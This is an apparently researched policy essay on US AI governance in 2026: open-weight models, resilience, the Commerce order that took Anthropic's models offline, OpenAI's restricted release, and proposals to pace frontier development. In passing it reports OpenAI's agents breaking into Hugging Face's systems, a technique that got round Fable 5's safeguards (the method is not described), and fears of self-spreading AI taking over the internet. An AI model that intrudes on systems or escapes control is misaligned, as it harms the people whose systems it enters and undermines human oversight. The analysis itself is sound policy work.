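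The American government has mostly left open models alone. In July 2026 it was considering bans on particular Chinese models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. On 4 August the White House told AI companies that its new voluntary testing programme would not cover open models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. By mid-October the government had not imposed a general ban, and Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, instead describes restrictions on government purchases and support for American open models.

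Exempting open models from testing makes little sense if the aim is to prevent irreversible mistakes, because a company can repair or withdraw a model it hosts but can't recall weights it has published. But the White House can't easily make a Chinese developer submit to tests, and a ban on open models would hurt many American firms. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* cites a survey in which nearly half of the start-up founders used open models in their products. It also raises the question of whether a ban would cover a Chinese model that an American company had improved. Vagle (2026) points out in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, so requiring a licence to publish them might also conflict with the right to free speech.

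### How far behind open models are

On 3 December 2026 the best open model was about three months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, identified the first publicly available closed model to reach each open model's score on an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true gap may be longer, because companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

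Open models may be further behind at hacking. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimated in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed frontier on cybersecurity, though the American government estimated about four. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports a lag of four to seven months for two earlier Chinese models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

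Most of the best open models are Chinese. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, Chinese models' share of business use rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* ("Over 60% of the AI models companies use are now Chinese"). OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic don't appear in its figures.

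These releases weaken any limit that the United States adopts alone. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, four weeks after Moonshot published the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the American government had forbidden Amazon to publish, attackers would have lost very little. China could restrict the supply more effectively. It proposed export rules in October, and if officials applied them to published weights, some future versions of GLM and Kimi might never appear abroad.

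### Strengthening society instead of restricting access

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want a broad range of defences and call resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from misuse, the most neglected of them. They believe AI will transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. They criticise AI executives who expect superintelligence to remove that limit, and industry critics who share that expectation and so focus on slowing AI down. They also criticise people who protect existing institutions from any disruption. Kapoor and his colleagues think institutions provide stability but need serious reform, and their new research organisation, STABL, plans to propose reforms.

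*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay about a paper by Bernardi and colleagues, divides the practical measures into avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose a criminal wants to use an open model to shut down a hospital's computers. Police can deter the attack by catching people who attempt similar ones (avoidance). Software companies can fix flaws, and the hospital can install the fixes promptly (defence). If the attack succeeds, the hospital can restore its records from offline backups (remedy). The essay's own examples of remedies are a city that can restart its power grid after a total shutdown and a country willing to rerun an election if a deepfake deceives voters. Against biological attacks, the equivalents would include screening orders for dangerous DNA, testing sewage for new germs, and keeping factories ready to make vaccines.

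Some of these measures are cheap compared with the damage they could prevent. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders to whom Anthropic gave Mythos found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. If an engineer needed five days to repair each one, at $1,000 a day, the repairs would cost about $50 million. Rerunning a British general election would cost roughly £140 million, judging by government spending on the 2017 election. Spare vaccine factories would cost far more, because somebody has to pay for them even in years when nobody needs them.

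The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit behind OpenAI, has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience", according to ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*. When the foundation first announced a commitment of that size, in October 2025, it also covered health research. Total spending on resilience is hard to budget for because people use the word in so many ways. More than 50 experts gave ITPro their views on the term but did not agree on its meaning. RAND (2026), an American research institute, proposes resilience as the central goal of AI policy and defines it as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, but this definition could describe almost any useful public spending.

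Resilience avoids the danger of arbitrary power better than licensing does, because no official decides who may use a model. But it does little about the externality, since hospitals and power companies that have to protect themselves from a model bear costs that its developer created. A government could tax developers to pay for the defences, but it can't easily tax a foreign company that gives its model away, so taxpayers would pay for much of the protection.

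### How governments could lose the option to stop

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has the opposite worry. Governments may one day conclude that AI has become too dangerous to develop further, and find that they can no longer stop it. To see how this could happen, Barnett describes what stopping would require. Countries would ban training above a computing threshold, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that made the threshold useless, and inspect one another. He then lists 15 developments that could make such a system unworkable and rates five of them as almost impossible to reverse. They are:

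- continued progress in algorithms;
- new approaches that need much less computation for training;
- the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model;
- the release of such a model;
- the release of AI that can spread and survive without human help.

Progress in algorithms is a problem even if nobody publishes a dangerous model. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. An ability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about four years at the slow rate and 14 months at the fast one. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, and might eventually have to monitor ordinary computers.

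Barnett wants governments to prepare now by tracking AI chips, keeping chip manufacturing in few hands, requiring companies to report dangerous capabilities and beginning talks with China. He expects the burden today to be relatively small. That is plausible for reporting and talks, but some of the other measures would centralise power even if governments never used them to stop AI. For example, he suggests limiting chip sales to small buyers and offering them remote access instead, which would make them depend on a few large cloud companies. New chips would work only if they reported their location, which a government could use to watch their owners.

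He also argues that governments should act early because nobody can recognise the point of no return in advance. This is a good reason to take precautions that impose little burden, but a weaker reason to take burdensome ones, because the argument applies equally well however far away the danger is.

### Whether open weights really spread power

Amodei doubts that open models do much to prevent the concentration of power. In an exchange with the investor Gavin Baker, he argued that they mostly shift power to whoever has the most computing hardware, roughly the frontier laboratories and perhaps the hardware companies. If everyone has the same model, a company with 800,000 processors can run 100,000 times as many copies as a start-up with eight. He thinks fair rules can restrain the large companies better than open models can, while leaving room for those models and dealing with their particular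 risks.

The hardware requirements support him. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. The report recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run Kimi K3, an earlier version of Moonshot's model. The best open model that fitted on a single processor scored 23 points below the top of the index Mozilla used.

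But a start-up can rent an open model from any of several competing hosts, so no single company can cut it off. Anthropic's customers had no such protection in June 2026, when the company withdrew two models after a government order. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, closed models blocked Hugging Face staff's attempts to analyse the attack, so the staff ran a Chinese open model on their own computers, according to the Atlantic Council. Open weights can therefore make users more independent without making them equal. Amodei also has a commercial interest in his argument, since open models compete with Anthropic's.

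Criminals with small budgets could use open models for cyberattacks, because a single attack can be very cheap. They may gain little in work that needs thousands of copies running for months, such as AI research. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox with $1,000 of computing, by studying repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

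### Attack and defence

That experiment shows that publishing a repair can also reveal the flaw to attackers, which makes resilience harder. Defenders therefore have to deliver repairs faster as well as find more flaws. This seems achievable in software, because defenders can use the same models as attackers and one repair protects everyone who installs it. Defenders also had a head start of about four months between the announcement of Mythos and the release of GLM-5.3. But a hospital with old equipment that nobody can update gains little from a head start, and The Decoder reports the British institute's warning that the shrinking gap leaves defenders less time to prepare.

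Defending against a new germ is harder, because a vaccine takes months to develop and produce, and a single successful attack could kill millions. The best argument for resilience here is that making a biological weapon takes laboratory skill and materials as well as instructions. Resilience can work if those obstacles remain even when a model can coach a beginner through the process, but nobody can be sure they will.

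Control also depends on some ability being so dangerous that no affordable defence is good enough. Officials must be able to recognise that ability before a developer publishes the weights, and every country that can build such a model must restrain its own developers. If one country doesn't, the others can only delay the release, though Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time.

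How useful that time is depends on the threat. A few months may be enough to repair the most important software against hacking, as long as defenders get the model first. The same delay would achieve much less against biological weapons. A limit on publishing models that substantially help with such weapons would have to last for years, and China would have to enforce it too.

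## The United States withdraws a model: the Anthropic order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two newest models within hours of a US Commerce Department order barring foreign nationals from using them. It could act that quickly because its models run on computers it controls. Both withdrawn models were available again by 1 July. The US government had taken them off the market without a law written for the purpose, a public standard or a published explanation.

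### A review that companies could refuse

American policy began to change in April, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its hacking abilities. The Trump administration had promised to free AI developers from regulation, but officials now drafted an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The White House invited AI executives to a signing in late May, then abruptly postponed it (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a powerful model before the developer shared it with anyone else. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The version President Trump signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, allows up to 30 days.

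The order was published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic intelligence agency, uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then let the government examine such a model before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom they and the government choose together. The order calls this framework voluntary and states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing.

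Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026), an essay published before the Anthropic order, points out that the 30 days run only until the trusted partners get the model, not until the public does. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves. If the government took 30 days and the partners another 90, the public would wait four months, and by then a free Chinese model might be just as good.

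The order could also do very little. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that it would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks.

### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, has strong protections against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. The company had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection, according to a source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*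 (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested and approved Fable 5.

On 11 June Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning. At 1 p.m. on 12 June, according to Axios' source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe. Anthropic left them online. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

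### Why a rule about foreigners affected everyone

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country, or providing it to any "foreign person" anywhere, "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). It did not tell the company to switch anything off. American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The letter therefore covered a German customer in Berlin, a German engineer working in Chicago on a temporary visa, and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

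Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The restriction took effect at once, and the letter threatened prompt criminal and civil penalties. Many people also used the models through programs that sent requests automatically. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to clients, warns that a business might have to trace every such connection. Anthropic's only quick way to comply was to disable both models for everyone, including Americans.

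Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted this result and used export controls to get it. The 90-minute demand to take the models down altogether supports that reading.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs an export licence. It has often used these letters to stop semiconductor sales to China, but it had never before used one to restrict an AI model. The claim that access to a model counts as an export is novel, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

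The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds several weaknesses in that claim. The regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from everywhere, including America's allies. Users of Fable 5 receive its answers but never the model itself. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not the same as its release. The government might reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. But finished computer programs can also be reverse-engineered, with effort, yet the rules on foreigners inside the United States exempt such programs.

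In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the legal framework was at least plausible. Some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. But that would be a reason to control those answers, and the government would still have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop them. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

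### Two accounts of 12 June

The government says it imposed the controls after Anthropic refused to fix a flaw in the model. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the flaw. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls when he would not. White House officials called the controls a last resort (Nolan, 2026). They spent about 24 hours trying to arrange a voluntary withdrawal, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by taking the report seriously and fixing the flaw or pausing access.

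Anthropic says it was never told what the threat was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, the company described the flaw as narrow and said it had exposed only a few minor weaknesses, which other public models could also find. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic also argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so a rule that withdrew a model for any narrow flaw would stop nearly all new releases.

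The two sides give conflicting accounts of whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond, and neither has published a record of the calls. On the technical question, Anthropic has offered much more evidence. It later reported that every model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could match the most serious result in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but some outsiders agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity firm Luta Security and had read the report at Anthropic's request, said the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

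The government has published no technical evidence. Nolan cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the flaw. If true, that would be a much better reason for haste. But Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never mentioned it.

### The terms on which access returned

Access returned in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time and to tighten the controls again if circumstances changed.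 On 30 June a second letter removed the licence requirement for both models, ending the controls after 18 days.

Anthropic changed its product and made promises to the government. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, at the price of refusing more harmless requests from programmers. It also made four commitments:

- to give the government early access to models that greatly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
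- to tell officials quickly about serious ways round those safeguards;
- to provide staff and computing for joint research;
- to work on a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

Some of this continued work that Anthropic was already doing with the government. Nobody outside the talks knows which items Commerce insisted on. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a phrase that could cover much more than cybersecurity. The executive order of 2 June had asked developers to offer early access voluntarily, and Anthropic promised it while the government was still deciding when the company's main product could go back on sale.

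### OpenAI waits for permission

In June the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its new model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company knew it might have to release GPT-5.6 in stages, but did not expect the government to approve each customer and allow only about 20 at first.

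OpenAI released the model to this small group on 26 June. Its *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* said that such a process should not become the long-term default. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that cooperating was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible, The Information reported. On 8 July the government cleared a broad launch.

The government finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it restricted developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

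### Licensing without a law

People who disagree about much else in AI policy have described this as licensing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), it calls the framework voluntary in name only, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration and prefers private auditors to a central regulator, had called the executive order a disguised licensing system as soon as Trump signed it. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he adds that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get a licence.

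The label fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. Anthropic faced a formal licence requirement, under a real, though doubtful, legal power, for a product already on sale. OpenAI held back a finished product because officials asked it to, although no law required it. An administration official told Axios that any future model at the level of Mythos would have to go through the government, which is hard to reconcile with the denial in the executive order ten days earlier.

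Companies could decline to take part, so Just Security's essay did not call the order a licence, but it warned that leading companies might have good reasons to accept. The order tells agencies to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group. A large developer with friends in the White House could help write secret rules, become a trusted partner, and get new models months before its smaller competitors. The essay quotes a law firm that was already advising clients to approach the agencies early to become trusted partners. On this view, discretion leads to regulatory capture as well as arbitrary power, because companies that can't read the rules have to cultivate the officials who apply them.

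The Center for American Progress gives examples of what such officials could do. They could name one political party a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other. They could delay one company's model while a competitor in which the president's family had invested went ahead. They could also demand changes to a model's political answers as an unwritten condition of release, as Chinese officials do. No evidence has emerged that any of this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out under a secret framework. China's system is more open in one respect, because developers there can read a national standard with pass marks.

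### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic had particular reason to suspect the government's motives. Earlier in 2026 it had refused a Pentagon contract that would have allowed the military to use its models for "all lawful purposes", because it objected to fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic challenged this in court. After the export order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that each day proved the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out for good.

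Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) observes that Commerce never explained why it had singled out Anthropic, and that public guidance could have ended the speculation. Ball said he could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme concern for national security.

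The alarm was probably genuine. It began with Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered, and two weeks later officials also restricted OpenAI, which was on much better terms with them. Lutnick lifted the controls within three weeks, whereas a government seeking revenge might have kept them longer. Bad relations may still explain why officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes but made a polite request to OpenAI, though OpenAI could also agree more easily because its model was not yet on sale.

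Suspicion of retaliation can do harm even if it is unfounded. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government and announced the release in advance, but neither step protected it. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that AI companies might now tell the government less about their models. A developer that finds a flaw in its own safeguards could reasonably fear losing the product if it reports the flaw. The order also gave rivals a new way to hurt a competitor, since a few calls to senior officials had apparently been enough to start the process. In Anthropic's case, nobody has shown that the callers acted in bad faith.

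### What the government could say for itself

Officials who believe that a widely used model can help attackers break into power stations can't safely wait for a long review. The second Boeing 737 MAX crash showed how dangerous waiting can be. Loveless (2026) gives an export lawyer's version of this argument in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, that officials should stop the export first and settle the technical merits later.

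Suspending a model can be sensible even when the alarm is probably false. Suppose, to use invented figures, that attackers have a 1% chance of using a flaw to cause $100 billion of damage before the developer repairs it. The expected damage is $1 billion, so a suspension that costs customers $500 million is worth ordering, even though it will prove unnecessary 99 times in 100.

However, the calculation includes only damage that the suspension prevents. If attackers can get the same help from a rival's model, taking Fable 5 offline leaves most of the danger in place. The most important factual dispute was therefore whether other models could do the same things, as Anthropic claimed. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Commerce whether it had tested the other models against the same standard (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier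 Model Export Controls*, 2026).

The government also had no statute designed for blocking a dangerous model, so officials used export law, the nearest power they had. Two days before the shutdown, Amodei himself had called for mandatory testing by outsiders and for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The missing statute explains why Commerce used export law, but not why it didn't tell Anthropic what the threat was. Commerce could have done that under any law, in a classified meeting if necessary.

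A better defence is that the government corrected or completed its action in 18 days, whereas American reactor reviews take more than a year. But that speed came from negotiation, and the letter set Lutnick no deadline. The model was also offline for 19 days, which is a fifth of the lead that the best closed models had over open ones in December.

The order also harmed customers. Legion LegalTech, a small company whose product relied on the models, told a court that the shutdown threatened its existence, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, argues that the order hurt people who use such models to defend computer systems. A British member of parliament said that the country's hospitals had been using Fable 5, and French politicians took the shutdown as proof that Europe needed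 AI that the US government could not shut off.

### Thresholds, deadlines, reasons and appeal

Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, accepts that the government should review the most capable models before release. Her *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes judging any such review mainly by its procedure. Neither the June order nor the framework, as far as the executive order describes it, does well on her main tests.

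| | Order on Anthropic's models | Review under the executive order |
|---|---|---|
| Public threshold | None | None, since the NSA sets it with classified tests |
| Deadline | None ("until further notice") | Up to 30 days for the government, no limit for the trusted-partner stage |
| Stated reasons | A risk of use by foreign military intelligence, without technical details | Officials share their assessment with developers "as appropriate" |
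| Way to challenge it | Negotiation with Commerce, or a lawsuit | The order creates no enforceable rights |

Officials have a fair reason to keep some of this secret. A list of the hacking tasks that worry the NSA would help hackers, and a developer that knew the exact test could train its model to pass. But a threshold can be public while the test behind it stays secret. De Mooy's precedent is the control of encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. For decades American export rules have published thresholds for key length, measured in bits, while the government's methods of assessing such products remained classified. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so length is a rough measure of how hard a code is to break. A company can count the bits before it builds the product, so it can tell whether the rules apply without asking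 anyone.

No single number measures how well a model can hack. De Mooy suggests a public threshold for training computation or measured ability as a first screen, followed by secret tests of the models that exceed it. Like the thresholds in existing laws, this one would misclassify some models, and officials would have to revise it. Officials could also set a threshold and name the abilities that concern them in plain words, as China's proposed export rules of October do.

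De Mooy wants a model to go on sale automatically when its review period ends, unless the government names a legal power and gives its reasons for using it. Without this default, an official can keep a model off the market by doing nothing, and risk no blame, which was the problem with American reactor reviews. But an overworked agency might miss the deadline and let a dangerous model through. Allowing a short extension, with written reasons, would reduce that risk.

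Explaining an order to the developer serves safety as well as fairness, because a developer that knows what officials have found can fix the problem. Anthropic produced a new filter once it had seen Amazon's report and worked through the evidence with the government. If officials had shared their evidence on 11 June, the company might have started a day or two earlier and perhaps avoided the shutdown. Written reasons would also have let other developers check their own models for the same flaw.

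The courts were too slow to provide an appeal. Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June, 11 days after the order, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic, which had the most at stake, negotiated instead of suing, and its plan to go public gave it another reason to end the dispute. A company in that position needs a reviewer who can act within days and who doesn't work for the official who signed the order. Several bills in Congress would write the power to block a model into law, and they could also create such a reviewer. Commerce could then suspend a model at once, as it did in June, and defend its evidence to the reviewer in a closed hearing the following week.

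## The call to slow AI development, and the cartel objection

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law that would let the government block dangerous models. Two days later, a Commerce Department order took the company's newest models offline. By September Amodei wanted the industry to slow down, and in November he outlined legislation to require it. Several rivals backed the idea within hours. Critics called the plan a cartel, because companies that agree to produce less usually do it to make more money.

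### From disclosure to pacing

In 2025 Anthropic supported disclosure rules such as California's SB 53. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (10 June 2026), Amodei explains that stricter rules had seemed premature because nobody knew what form the dangers would take. Anthropic had met the same problem in its own safety policy. He writes that a company given a fixed list of requirements could easily spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that turn out to matter very little.

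He thought the evidence had changed by 2026, especially with Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. He now compared frontier models to airliners and proposed mandatory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A government agency or licensed private testers would examine every model above a compute threshold. The government could block a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk of one of these dangers, and there would be protections against political favouritism.

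In an open letter on 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities grow, without stopping development. Some supporters want this for reasons other than preventing accidents or attacks. The blog post *We Should Slow Down* (2026) argues that society needs time to adapt, and that competition and debt push the companies to rush.

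Amodei adopted the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, though he published no calculation to support that timeframe.

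He had rejected calls for a pause in 2023 because he couldn't see what researchers would do with the time. The models of that year were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying them would have taught little about dangerous AI. Now he thought an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators inside every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with other governments, including China's.

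The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). President Trump, however, called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports. Later that month the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but Congress had passed nothing by the end of November.

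### The November proposals

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, therefore turned to legislation. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, sets out his five principles in some detail:

- **Risk assessments.** A company would have to assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
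- **Outside testing.** Government agencies or licensed organisations would test each model. The government could block its release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
- **Evaluators inside laboratories.** They would have the same access as employees, much as supervisors work inside banks.
- **A waiting period.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. Safety work would probably be exempt.
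- **Pacing.** An agency would set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each. It could block a model that lacked them even if the danger was not imminent.

The waiting period is the newest idea. Suppose each new model halves the time needed to build its successor. If the first successor takes eight months, the next ones take four, two and one, and soon a new generation arrives every week. With a 75-day wait, each round in which a new model improves the next would take at least that long, however good the models become. The company could keep working with its older models in the meantime.

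That still allows almost five rounds a year. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, called the waiting periods "too fast" and said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Amodei would let the agency extend the wait. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would let the government limit the growth of capabilities more directly.

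Anthropic has adopted its own wait of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed training its next one by at least six weeks, until January. It used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Amodei considers six weeks a long time in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. By the same reasoning, a company that waited 90 days alone could lose its lead, which is a good argument for requiring the wait by law rather than relying on companies to volunteer.

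The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the plan but doubts that it is strong enough to be effective. A company could write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals little. Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for SB 53 and a separate policy of its own. The laboratories have also given evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

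### When cooperation becomes a cartel

Suppose four laboratories each spend $10 billion a year on training new models to keep up with one another. If they agree to train half as often, each saves $5 billion and loses few customers, because no competitor has anything better to sell. Subscribers pay the same price for an older model, and they lose just as much whether the companies were worried about cyberattacks or profits.

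American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition, and a good motive is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court replied that anyone who thinks competition is too dangerous in some industry should ask Congress for an exemption.

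Much cooperation on safety is easier to defend. If OpenAI warns Google about a flaw in a common safeguard, or the two companies use the same test for biological risks, neither has promised to hold back a product. A joint limit on how fast models improve is much closer to the engineers' agreement. Amodei's second step included common standards and limits on progress, and he acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging".

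Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) says the waiver would let companies set safety standards together. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes it as permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. The second version would be far more useful for slowing development, but also far easier to abuse. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. That is true of shared tests and warnings, but a promise to delay the next model would be legally risky without one.

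On 18 September, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to an Associated Press report. They allege that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Companies don't break antitrust law merely by saying or doing similar things, so the subscribers have to show that the four made an agreement. The four endorsements came within nine hours, which could reflect either coordination or executives with similar views responding quickly to a widely read essay.

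The companies' next moves are better evidence, and they don't look much like a cartel's. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) recounts that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, and that OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later. Google then released four frontier models in about five weeks. However, even a weak lawsuit could discourage useful cooperation, because a company's lawyers may advise it to avoid the subject altogether.

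In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts what the government should do. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators can use guidance to explain which safety discussions are acceptable, and it is less likely than a safety exemption to end up protecting agreements on prices or release dates. But it doesn't prevent private lawsuits like the subscribers', and it can't legalise an agreement that the law forbids.

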